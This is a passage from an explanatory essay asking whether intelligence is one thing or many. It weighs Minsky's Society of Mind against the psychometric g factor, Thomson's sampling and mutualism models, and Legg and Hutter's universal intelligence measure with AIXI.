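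His first argument is that every method fails somewhere. A logical rule that begins "for all X" breaks down at the first exception, and everyday life is full of exceptions. The neural networks of the time were good at recognising patterns but bad at reasoning in steps. Even similarity depends on your purpose, since two armchairs may be equally good to sit in but very different to carry upstairs. Someone who relies on a single method has no way to recover when it fails.

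Minsky's second argument is about evolution. He thought researchers should have taken biology as their model, but that they wanted to explain intelligence as physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced a brain with thousands of specialised subsystems. In *The Emotion Machine*, he added that our ancestors lived in many environments and kept much of what had worked in each. Later additions also had to deal with the faults of earlier ones. Minsky suspected that many brain centres exist mainly to regulate others and prevent problems such as obsession or an inability to concentrate.

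He also argued that nobody had found a method that works for everything. Exhaustive search comes closest in principle, since a program could try every possible chain of actions, but the number of chains grows exponentially. To make the search manageable, the program needs knowledge about the kind of problem it is solving. This argument rests on what was known in 1990, so a better general method could overturn it, and some later researchers have proposed formal theories of such a method.

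The first argument for Minsky's view is the strongest. It shows that a capable mind needs many methods, but not that those methods come from many mechanisms, because one learning process might acquire them all. A student who learns to do algebra, read maps and play the piano has three skills, but perhaps only one way of learning.

Minsky considered whether a single huge network could learn everything by itself. He agreed that evolution shows this is possible in principle, because our brains came from one great learning search. But he thought it was hopeless in practice, because that search took a billion years and the lives of octillions of our ancestors. He seems to have been too pessimistic. Large language models learn from text that people have already written, so they don't have to repeat that history. They can also parse sentences, which he didn't expect networks to do without additional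 architecture, although they do have more built-in structure than the networks he was criticising.

The evolutionary argument makes a patchwork likely in brains but is much weaker evidence about machines. Evolution can also keep a general solution once it finds one. For example, almost all living things, from mushrooms to whales, use the same genetic code.

### One AI or many?

A shared mechanism might still explain very little about intelligence. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) argues that discovering how life began wouldn't tell a molecular biologist how tigers got their stripes. He thought AI researchers were wrong to suppose that a common mechanism explains and unifies every system in which it plays a part. He saw this mistake in both Newell, who hoped to express all knowledge as rules in a single kind of program, and the connectionists, who hoped that networks would provide universal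 mechanisms.

Papert wanted researchers to ask what a mechanism is good for. He discussed a connectionist experiment in which a small simulated network, which he called Exor, learned to tell whether two inputs were different. Each input was either 0 or 1, so there were only four possible pairs, but the network needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle. Papert thought it was more useful to ask why this task needed so many repetitions, and which tasks would need more or fewer, than to be impressed that the network learned or unimpressed that it took so long.

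He and Minsky had studied that kind of question in *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematical book about a very simple type of neural network. They found that a small one-layer network can easily distinguish triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is one connected object or several parts. They also proved that when one network has to do two tasks at once, the combined task can be harder than either alone by an arbitrarily large factor. Exor is a mild example, because the network had to learn to say yes to both "0 and 1" and "1 and 0", and each was much easier to learn separately.

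This is the closest Minsky and Papert came to a mathematical argument for separate mechanisms. If combining tasks in one network is sometimes very inefficient, it makes sense to use separate ones. But they proved the result for particular simple networks. Papert thought connectionists should assume their newer networks might have the same problem until someone showed otherwise. He also warned that networks scale badly, but later networks have scaled far better than he expected.

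The tiger argument doesn't depend on that prediction. Even if one training procedure produced every ability of a language model, we would still have to find out how the model does arithmetic and how it translates French, and the two might work quite differently. The same point limits what Minsky can claim. In his own theory, K-lines all do the same simple job of switching on other agents, and difference-engines all reduce differences, although Singh notes that there is no single way to build a difference-engine because there is no single way to compare different representations. The theory is therefore largely uniform at the lowest level and more diverse at higher ones, so whether a mind has one mechanism or many depends on which level you mean.

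### Is it specific enough to be a theory?

Minsky wrote in the Prologue to *The Society of Mind* that nothing in the book is very technical. It has hundreds of ideas about mechanisms but no equations for predicting how a given collection of agents will behave. Singh, who was sympathetic, says that few people have tried to implement much of the theory, partly because the book presents the ideas in fragments and at several different levels.

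The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of the book in 1991, including Matthew Ginsberg's and George Reeke's, both titled *The society of mind*. Minsky (1991) responded to all four in a 26-page paper, *Society of Mind*. Michael Dyer's review offered alternatives to Minsky's proposals for representing frames in a connectionist system. Frames, Minsky's structures for representing a thing together with its properties and relations, are an important part of the theory. If an expert can replace Minsky's version with several others without changing the rest, the theory is not a very precise account of how a mind works.

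This vagueness makes the theory hard to refute. If a person does something that the known agents can't explain, Minsky can always propose another agent. In the distance calculation, just two assumptions, a failure rate and whether failures coincide, changed the result by a factor of almost 800. Minsky doesn't supply numbers like these for any real ability, so his readers can't work out how much diversity a mind needs.

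In an early paper quoted by Singh, Minsky anticipated complaints about the lack of detail and replied that the details of a theory will miss the point if machines that use it can't be made to think. He thought that ideas about the brain suffered from "a poverty of sophisticated conceptions", and offered his own to encourage others. He also believed that when theories explain so little, researchers should add parts to them and simplify them later.

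It is a reasonable defence of the book as a source of ideas. Singh mentions, for example, that the theory directly inspired Pattie Maes's planning system, which she built out of distributed agents. But the defence is much weaker for the diversity claim, which is supposed to be true of actual minds. Papert wrote that he and Minsky, who knew perceptrons extremely well, sometimes struggled for years to prove an intuition about them or find out that it was wrong. He wondered at people who felt sure of their intuitions about computers or human minds. A society of thousands of agents is far more complicated than a perceptron, so the same caution should apply to *The Society of Mind*.

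### Who chooses the method?

The objection that matters most for general intelligence is that a general faculty might choose which method to use. If Minsky is right that people have hundreds of methods, something has to pick the right one, and people who were better at picking would be better at almost everything. That faculty would be general intelligence in the sense of a common cause, and Minsky would only have moved it from the methods to the process that chooses among them.

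He would reply that there are also many choosers, each of them local. Each critic recognises one type of trouble. In his 1990 paper, he argued that managers can't deal with every detail below them, so they work from summaries. He also wanted several agencies to supervise each agency, with "watchers to watch each watcher", so that none gains too much control.

Minsky's choosers need not lead to an infinite regress, with a chooser for every chooser, because each can be much simpler than the mind it helps to explain. He described a "B-brain", a part of the brain connected only to another part, the "A-brain", and not to the outside world. A B-brain can notice that the A-brain is repeating itself without understanding the problem the A-brain is working on. Detecting repetition takes very little intelligence, so this fits Minsky's rule that no agent may be intelligent.

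But a simple mechanism can still be useful for many kinds of tasks. The B-brain doesn't need to understand the problem, so it could be just as useful in a chess game as in an argument with a landlord. The same is true of the critic that changes strategy after a series of failures. Someone with a better version of such a mechanism might do better at many unrelated tasks. So Minsky's reply shows that the chooser doesn't have to be a little intelligent person inside the head, but it doesn't rule out a common cause of ability across tasks.

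Minsky's theory even contains some parts designed to be general. Singh describes agents called "pronomes", which control short-term memory. Most are specialised, for places or shapes, say, but some connect to most of the agencies in the brain and can help to describe almost anything. Minsky thought there might be only a few of these general pronomes, because each needs so many connections. A shared resource like that could easily limit a wide range of abilities.

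One of Minsky's own examples also supports this idea. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient called Elliot, who had lost parts of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. Elliot still seemed intelligent, but when asked to sort documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them or trying to decide whether to sort them by date, size or subject. Damasio suggested that a loss of emotion might have impaired his ability to make decisions. Minsky thought the damage might instead have affected critics that normally start large changes in thinking, and that Elliot had lost both his decisiveness and his emotions as a result.

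Elliot's case partly fits the diversity claim, since he kept most of his mental abilities when he lost the ability to manage them. But he had trouble planning both the next few hours and the months and years ahead, so the damage seems to have affected something that many activities share. Although one case can't show whether that was a single mechanism or several neighbouring ones, it suggests that some of the choosers are less local than Minsky's reply requires.

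## Does the general factor in human test scores show a single faculty?

If some part of the mind helps with many kinds of task, as Elliot's case suggests, people's scores on different mental tests should be correlated. Psychologists have known for more than a century that they are, and many attribute the correlation to a single faculty of general intelligence. If they are right, the correlation is the best evidence against Minsky's view.

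### The case for g

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Somebody who is good at maths puzzles, for example, is more likely to have a large vocabulary. Spearman explained this by proposing that every test measures a general factor, plus a factor specific to that test. According to *Learning Abilities and Disabilities*, he called the general factor *g* to avoid the many connotations of the word "intelligence". He therefore shared some of Minsky's distrust of the word, but he thought the general factor was one real thing.

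Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, proposed seven separate abilities instead, including verbal comprehension, memory and spatial visualisation. But people's scores on these abilities are correlated too. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test scores and concluded that abilities form a hierarchy, with many narrow ones at the bottom, a few broad ones above them and *g* at the top. The current version of this hierarchy has 16 broad abilities, according to *Beyond Simple Averaging*, a 2026 paper on combining test results. Defenders of *g* therefore agree with Minsky that people have many abilities, but think these abilities share something important.

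In a typical set of tests, *g* accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports a larger share, 66%, for language models. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) notes that a wide range of sensible test batteries give very similar estimates of *g*. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared three batteries that the same adults had taken and found that the three *g* factors were almost perfectly correlated. If *g* were only an average of the tests in a battery, you might expect it to change when the tests did.

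About half of the variation in scores between people is also stable from age 11 to about 80, according to an article in *The Psychologist*. Genes that affect one ability tend to affect others. *Learning Abilities and Disabilities* reports genetic correlations above 0.5, and often close to 1, between different abilities.

Finally, the scores predict things outside the testing room. A 2015 meta-analysis by Bettina Roth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence scores and school grades. For job performance, psychologists long quoted a correlation of 0.51, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected their data, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. A correlation of 0.31 is still useful to an employer, although it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in performance.

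All this is good evidence that an overall score measures something stable and useful. To show that it measures a single cause, defenders of *g* also need to rule out other explanations for the same correlations.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis, the method Spearman invented, explains correlations between many measurements by a smaller number of factors that nobody measures directly. Suppose you rescale every test so that the average score is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. In a model with one factor, a person's score on test *i* is

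zᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

Here *g* is the person's level of the general factor, and λᵢ, the test's "loading", is how strongly the test depends on it. Everything peculiar to that test, including luck, goes into sᵢ. If these specific parts have nothing to do with *g* or with each other, then *g* is the only reason for two tests to correlate, and the correlation is the product of their loadings:

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

For example, suppose that a memory test has a loading of 0.5, a test of rotating shapes in your head 0.6, a vocabulary test 0.7 and a reasoning test 0.8. The model gives these correlations:

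| | Memory | Rotation | Vocabulary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | – | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Rotation | 0.30 | – | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary | 0.35 | 0.42 | – | 0.56 |
| Reasoning | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.56 | – |

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that comes from *g*. The four squares average 43.5%, so these made-up tests are fairly typical of real ones.

Researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with the correlations and looking for loadings that would produce them. Spearman noticed that if there is only one factor, certain products of correlations have to be equal. In the table, memory–vocabulary times rotation–reasoning is 0.35 × 0.48 = 0.168, and memory–reasoning times rotation–vocabulary is 0.40 × 0.42, which is also 0.168. When real correlations nearly passed this test, he took that as evidence for a general factor.

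A factor can be a cause of test scores or just a summary of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares a set of cheap thermometers with an economic index. The thermometers roughly agree because the temperature causes all their readings. An economic index also summarises many measurements, but a rise in the index doesn't make companies do well.

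People who think *g* is like temperature should be able to say what *g* is, but after a century of research psychologists still don't agree. They have suggested mental speed, working memory (which holds and manipulates information for a few seconds), control of attention and even the working of mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy.

### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that Spearman's statistical test can't distinguish a single cause from many overlapping ones. Godfrey Thomson did not oppose mental testing, and according to *Intelligence, education and society*, he later devised dozens of tests for British schools and distributed them by the million.

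Thomson imagined a class of 36 boys who take ten tests, and used dice to produce their scores. Each boy got 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test only, and the other 36 counted towards between two and five tests. No die counted towards more than five of the ten, so there was no general factor. One test was the sum of 20 dice and another the sum of 21, for example, and they had five dice in common, which gives an expected correlation of

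5/√(20 × 21) = 0.244.

Thomson and his students threw all 5,220 dice and applied Spearman's criterion to the scores. The scores passed easily. He estimated that one would have to test more than a thousand boys to distinguish this arrangement from one with a real general factor.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson replied that other arrangements would work too, and in later papers he let each test draw its elements at random. This version needs only a little algebra. Suppose that a mind has N elements, which vary independently from person to person, and that test *i* uses each of them with probability pᵢ. Test *i* then uses about pᵢN elements, test *j* uses about pⱼN, and they share about pᵢpⱼN. If each score is the sum of the elements the test uses, the expected correlation is

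rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

This is the same as √pᵢ × √pⱼ, so it has exactly the form of the one-factor model, with √pᵢ as the loading.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and the four tests use shares of 0.25, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.64. The memory test uses 250 elements and the rotation test 360, with about 90 in common. Their correlation is 90/√(250 × 360) = 0.30, as before. The square roots of the four shares are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the other correlations in the table are also unchanged.

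About 28 of the 1,000 elements would be in all four tests by chance, but they aren't a hidden general factor. If you added six more tests that each used 49% of the elements, you would expect less than one element to be in all ten, and the correlations between the original four tests would not change.

*Measuring mental capacity*, a 2013 comparison of modern versions of the two models, concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable even though they imply very different things about how the brain works. Thomson argued that the correlations leave the question open, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction.

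### Are Thomson's elements just smaller pieces of g?

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson assumed what he was trying to explain away, because an element that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, and the shares are equivalent to loadings. He also points out that difficult problems often have several steps that must be done in the right order, and that independent elements do not explain how the mind organises those steps.

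Thomson's random model needs elements that are useful for all sorts of tests, but nothing in it makes a person who is strong in one element strong in the others, as a single cause would. Tredoux's complaint about order is fair, but it also applies to *g*, because a single number for each person doesn't explain how anybody solves a problem in steps.

The random model doesn't fit Minsky's view very well either, because a specialised agent like Grasp, from his block-building example, would not help with a vocabulary test. Thomson's original dice are closer to his view, since each die counted towards particular tests but not all of them.

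Some critics think that overlap is the wrong explanation. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of *g*, pointed out that repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards are only modestly correlated, although the tasks must have a lot in common. Some very narrow tests also have high loadings, which is odd if a high loading means that a test uses a large part of the mind. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, raised the more basic objection that some of the abilities that correlate appear to be anatomically or functionally independent, in which case overlap can't explain why they correlate.

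### Abilities that help each other grow

Two abilities can become correlated without sharing any parts if each helps the other to develop. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues turned this idea into a theory called mutualism, with an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit each other:

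dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, where j ≠ i

The left side is how fast ability *i* is growing. The first term on the right is the growth it would have by itself, which starts at a rate aᵢ and slows as the ability approaches its limit Kᵢ, which depends on the person's genes and environment. The second term is the help it gets from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*.

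When growth stops, the equation reduces to xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Suppose a child's vocabulary and reasoning each have a limit of 100, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2. Both end up at 125. If another child has a vocabulary limit of 110 but the same reasoning limit, vocabulary ends up at about 135 and reasoning also rises, to about 127.

If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount across a population, this help alone produces a correlation of about 0.38. With more abilities, mutualism can produce the whole pattern Spearman found. Van der Maas and colleagues note that if all the abilities help each other equally, mutualism and a one-factor model with equal loadings give exactly the same correlations.

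Unlike Thomson's model, mutualism is a claim about development, so researchers can test it by following the same people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) followed 785 adolescents and young adults. Those who began with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and vice versa, and mutualism fitted the data better than a model in which *g* drove the changes. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight.

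These results are less certain than they look. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) re-examined a newer study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren. That study had reported that learning to connect pieces of information and solving unfamiliar problems reinforce each other. They simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. Only the original kind of model suggested that either ability improved the other. When they ran the analysis backwards in time, which should reverse the sign of a real effect, the effect stayed positive. A model in which neither ability influenced the other also fitted the data very well. Sorjonen had made similar objections to the 2017 study.

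With only 160 children, a weak effect would be easy to miss. But if models with and without mutual help fit equally well, following people over time hasn't solved the problem Thomson found.

### Bottlenecks instead of a general ability

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a version of Thomson's idea in which the elements are psychological processes. Some are specific to verbal, spatial or other kinds of task. Others are "executive" processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between tasks. Many tests require some executive processes, but no single process is necessary for all of them.

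According to the theory, one spatial process can make up for another that is weak, but good spatial processes can't make up for weak executive ones. Suppose a person's spatial processes are good enough for 90% of the items on a test, but their executive processes are good enough for only 30%. If the two are independent, the person solves 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the items. Executive processes are therefore a bottleneck for many kinds of tasks.

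This theory is the closest to Minsky's. He thought the mind has many critics and managers, which also supervise other processes. Kovacs and Conway add an explanation of why people's test scores should correlate if he was right.

Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, checked that the explanation could work by simulating 1,000 people, each with 200 processes whose strengths were independent of one another. Fifty of the processes were executive, and the rest handled verbal tasks, spatial tasks or fluid reasoning, the kind needed for unfamiliar problems. A typical verbal item used 14 verbal processes and six executive ones, while a fluid reasoning item used six fluid processes and 14 executive ones. A standard model with *g* at the top fitted the simulated scores almost perfectly, although the simulation contained no general ability.

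In the simulation, tests of three different executive processes each explained a separate part of *g*. But when Conway and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies of real people, with 243, 234 and 945 participants, only one of the executive measures explained any part of *g* that the others didn't. They attribute this to the tests, since no real test isolates a single process. That may be right, but a defender of *g* can argue just as reasonably that the executive measures overlap because they all draw on one general ability.

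Experiments can get closer to what happens inside a person. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023), people did worse on a difficult test of abstract patterns while doing a second task that occupied their executive attention. A second task that only took up short-term storage for sounds or images made no such difference. Executive processes therefore seem to matter for this kind of reasoning, but the experiment can't show how many there are.

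### Evidence from the brain

The neuroscientist John Duncan has argued that one network of brain regions supports many kinds of thinking. This "multiple-demand" network, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes more active during all sorts of difficult tasks. Lesion studies suggest that it is also necessary for such thinking. According to *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026), the more of the network a patient has lost, the worse their fluid intelligence, while damage to nearby language regions has no such effect.

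This is some of the best evidence for a common cause. It counts against a mind made only of separate specialists, which Minsky never believed in. But a single network can contain many mechanisms. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* (2026) describes the network's proposed function as building a model of the important events in a task and binding them in the right roles. That could easily require several different processes.

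Adam Hampshire and colleagues tried to show in *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012) that the network does divide. They scanned 16 people doing 12 tests and found that short-term memory and reasoning relied on different networks. The scores of more than 44,000 people who took the tests online fell into similar groups, with a third for verbal tests. Hampshire and colleagues concluded that the groups correlate because most tests use more than one network, which is essentially Thomson's explanation.

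Richard Haier and colleagues objected in 2014 that a sample of 16 people was far too small to support such a strong claim about the brain. In the same year, Michael Ashton and colleagues compared a model with *g* at the top with one in which each test drew on a blend of independent abilities, and found that the model with *g* fitted better. This is good evidence against three independent abilities, but much weaker evidence against hundreds of overlapping elements, because those can produce the same correlations as *g*.

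In a much larger study, *Cognition disconnected* (August 2026), Sozer, Griffis and colleagues used 23 tests to examine 473 patients with damage to particular parts of the brain. They estimated each patient's *g* and mapped which damage went with a low score. That damage was in the area where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, in nearby hearing regions, and in the connections beneath them. When they removed *g* from the scores for language, memory, speed and visuospatial ability, the maps for those abilities became more distinct. Some of this is unsurprising, because removing what the scores have in common should make their maps less similar.

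The location is surprising given Duncan's work. The title of a lesion study by Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, points to yet another place. The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Several of the tests that Sozer and colleagues used involve naming, repeating or understanding words, so damage to language areas on the left would lower many scores at once. If so, the map shows which brain regions that set of tests depends on most, and a different set might have produced a different map.

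### Differences between people

Even if *g* has a single cause, the cause may not be a mechanism for thinking. A car's headlights, radio and windscreen wipers work in different ways, but an old battery makes all of them worse. If you tested these parts in a thousand cars, the scores would be correlated, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor. You could learn from it that the parts share some influence that varies from car to car, but not how a radio works.

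Something similar may be true of people. Poor health or lack of sleep could affect hundreds of different mechanisms at once, and so could a gene that affects every brain cell. High genetic correlations between abilities are therefore compatible with the diversity claim. *g* is about why some people have more of an ability than others, which is a separate question from Minsky's about what produces the ability.

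If psychologists had never found a general factor, that wouldn't have proved Minsky right either. Suppose every human brain had the same general learning procedure, and it worked equally well in everyone. It would explain nearly everything people can do, but it would not contribute to *g*, because factor analysis only picks up differences between people.

Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, tested whether abilities that vary together across children also vary together within each child. In one of their studies, 155 children aged about five to seven did three attention tasks in 30 sessions. Children who did better than others on one task tended to do better on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.721. The correlation between a child doing better than usual on one task and doing better than usual on the others was 0.457. It fell to 0.245 after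 the researchers adjusted for each child's steady improvement and for effects that carried over between sessions or were common to all the children.

The gap was also large in a second study, which tested 313 children three times, a year apart. The average correlation across nine tasks was 0.127 between children but 0.027 within them. The children's *g* scores were quite stable over the two years (a correlation of 0.809), but the children who improved most in the first year were not the ones who improved most in the second.

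A defender of *g* can accept these results. If *g* is a stable trait, it hardly changes from one session to the next, so it can't produce much correlation within a child. Changes are also harder to measure accurately than levels. But the results are a problem for anyone who thinks *g* drives a child's development, because the children had stable *g* scores but very unstable patterns of growth.

### What would separate the explanations

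More correlations of the usual kind won't settle this. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead. Each person's scores on four tests can be plotted as a point in four dimensions. A one-factor model implies that, without measurement error, all the points lie on a single line. If the tests draw on more elements than there are tests, the points can lie anywhere. But real scores contain error and a part specific to each test, so it would be hard to tell points scattered around a line from points with no underlying line.

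Changing one ability and seeing what happens to the others would be more informative. Suppose a year of lessons improves children's vocabulary. If *g* is the only link between abilities, and the lessons improve only the part that is specific to vocabulary, the children's reasoning should stay the same. If Thomson is right, they should improve on other tests that use the same elements as soon as they learn to use those elements better. Mutualism predicts that reasoning will also improve, but gradually, and even if it shares no elements with vocabulary.

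The 30 sessions of attention practice are a partial test of this kind. Demetriou and colleagues used 64 statistical models to look for benefits to abilities the children had not practised, and found none that survived correction for the number of tests. This is evidence against theories in which attention is a strong bottleneck or abilities help each other a lot. But the study had no comparison group and some of its measures were unreliable, so it doesn't rule out smaller effects, and mutualism needs only weak links between abilities.

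Training results can also be hard to interpret. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, a 2026 meta-analysis, points out that shared processes alone give no reason to expect practice on one task to help a second task more than practice on the second helps the first. When researchers find such a difference, they can usually explain it by adding another assumption. For a fair test, they would have to specify in advance which processes the two tasks share and how much each task should benefit from practice on the other.

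The explanations could all be partly right. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that tests overlap, that abilities strengthen each other, and that some processes, such as working memory, have more influence than others. If one process were influential enough, it might correlate almost perfectly with *g* without being its only cause.

The strongest evidence against Minsky's view would be an intervention on a single process that improved scores on every kind of test in proportion to the test's loading on the general factor. With the loadings in the table, a gain of 0.5 standard deviations in memory would come with gains of 0.6 in rotation, 0.7 in vocabulary and 0.8 in reasoning. Researchers would still have to show that the intervention had improved a way of thinking and not just increased the energy available to the brain.

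## The case for intelligence as one formal quantity

The general factor summarises differences between people, so it can't be used to compare a person with a dog or a chess computer. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that applies to all three. It defines intelligence by what a system achieves, regardless of how the system works internally.

Legg and Hutter, both computer scientists, started from definitions that psychologists had given. Most of these described an individual who succeeds at something in surroundings they don't fully know. They condensed these definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They use "agent" for anything that acts, from a fly to a computer program, whereas Minsky used it for the small mindless parts of a mind. They listed Minsky's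 own phrase, "the ability to solve hard problems", among the definitions that resemble theirs.

### The measure, term by term

At each step, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this description if the reward marks success.

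The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments where the total reward is at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. E contains every such environment that a computer could simulate, including games of chance. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have equal weight.

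K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program. The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

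Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58 for k = 5. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, perhaps without realising it. Since simple environments count for more, the measure favours agents that also use it.

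The measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A program that only records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher. It scores higher still if it also remembers its previous action, and higher again if it looks two steps ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already described, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

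Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter say that they were offering a definition and that practical tests would have to approximate it.

### One quantity, any number of mechanisms

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and don't require any particular set of them. This is the best answer to Minsky that a formal definition can give. You can compare a horse, a bicycle and a train by how far each gets in an hour, although they have almost no mechanism in common. Similarly, you could accept everything Minsky says about critics and K-lines and still place every mind on one scale.

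The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a machine did well in a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" how it did so.

Their definition is also incompatible with the observer claim, since an agent's score stays the same after somebody explains how the agent works. The score doesn't depend on who found the solution either, so the birds that Minsky refused to credit with solving flight would score low only if their skills helped in few environments.

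They also disagree with Minsky about efficiency, on which he largely based his case for diversity. Their measure ignores how much computing an agent needs. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. An agent does score higher, however, if it learns from little experience.

### The weights can decide the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A does very well in the first and badly in the second, while agent B does better than A in the second.

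| | Reward in first | Reward in second | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.55 |

A is more intelligent under the first set of weights, but swapping the weights makes B more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. A scores 0.5 higher in the first environment and B scores 0.6 higher in the second, so A comes out ahead only if the first environment has more than 1.2 times the weight of the second. Changing the length of an environment's program by one bit changes its weight by a factor of two, which is enough to reverse the order.

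If one agent did better than another in every environment, it would rank higher whatever the weights were. The weights matter when agents are good at different things, as Minsky expected minds to be.

Legg and Hutter knew that human intelligence tests have this problem, since one test may contain more logic puzzles and another more language questions. They hoped that program length would supply weights that don't depend on anyone's culture. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, and without it the weights would need another justification.

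Even with Occam's razor, program length depends on the machine that runs the program, just as a task that takes one line in one programming language may take fifty in another. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a "reference machine". Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other with a translating program of fixed length, so switching machines changes complexities by at most a constant. But complexity is in the exponent of each weight, so a translator of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

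Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents, as long as the machines were simple.

### What a bad reference machine can do

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how large the effect could be. Whatever action AIXI takes first, there is an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight and all the others share the rest, the weighting still qualifies as universal, because every environment keeps some weight. But AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

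Leike and Hutter also proved that for any strategy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some choice of weights gives it nearly the highest possible score. They concluded that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective". In 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* described AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined". Three years later, Leike and Hutter called it a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

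AIXI itself can go wrong in the same way if its designers build it around a bad machine. Suppose the machine gives great weight to environments where any departure from a fixed routine means zero reward forever. AIXI will then follow the routine as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. It never finds out that the penalty isn't real, because finding out would mean departing from the routine. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

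Pure prediction is much safer. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed its theory around 1960. His method considers every program that would have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* traces part of this idea to Epicurus, who held that you should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence. Suppose only two programs fit some data, a 10-bit program that outputs 0 as the next digit and a 13-bit program that outputs 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probability of a 0 is 8/9.

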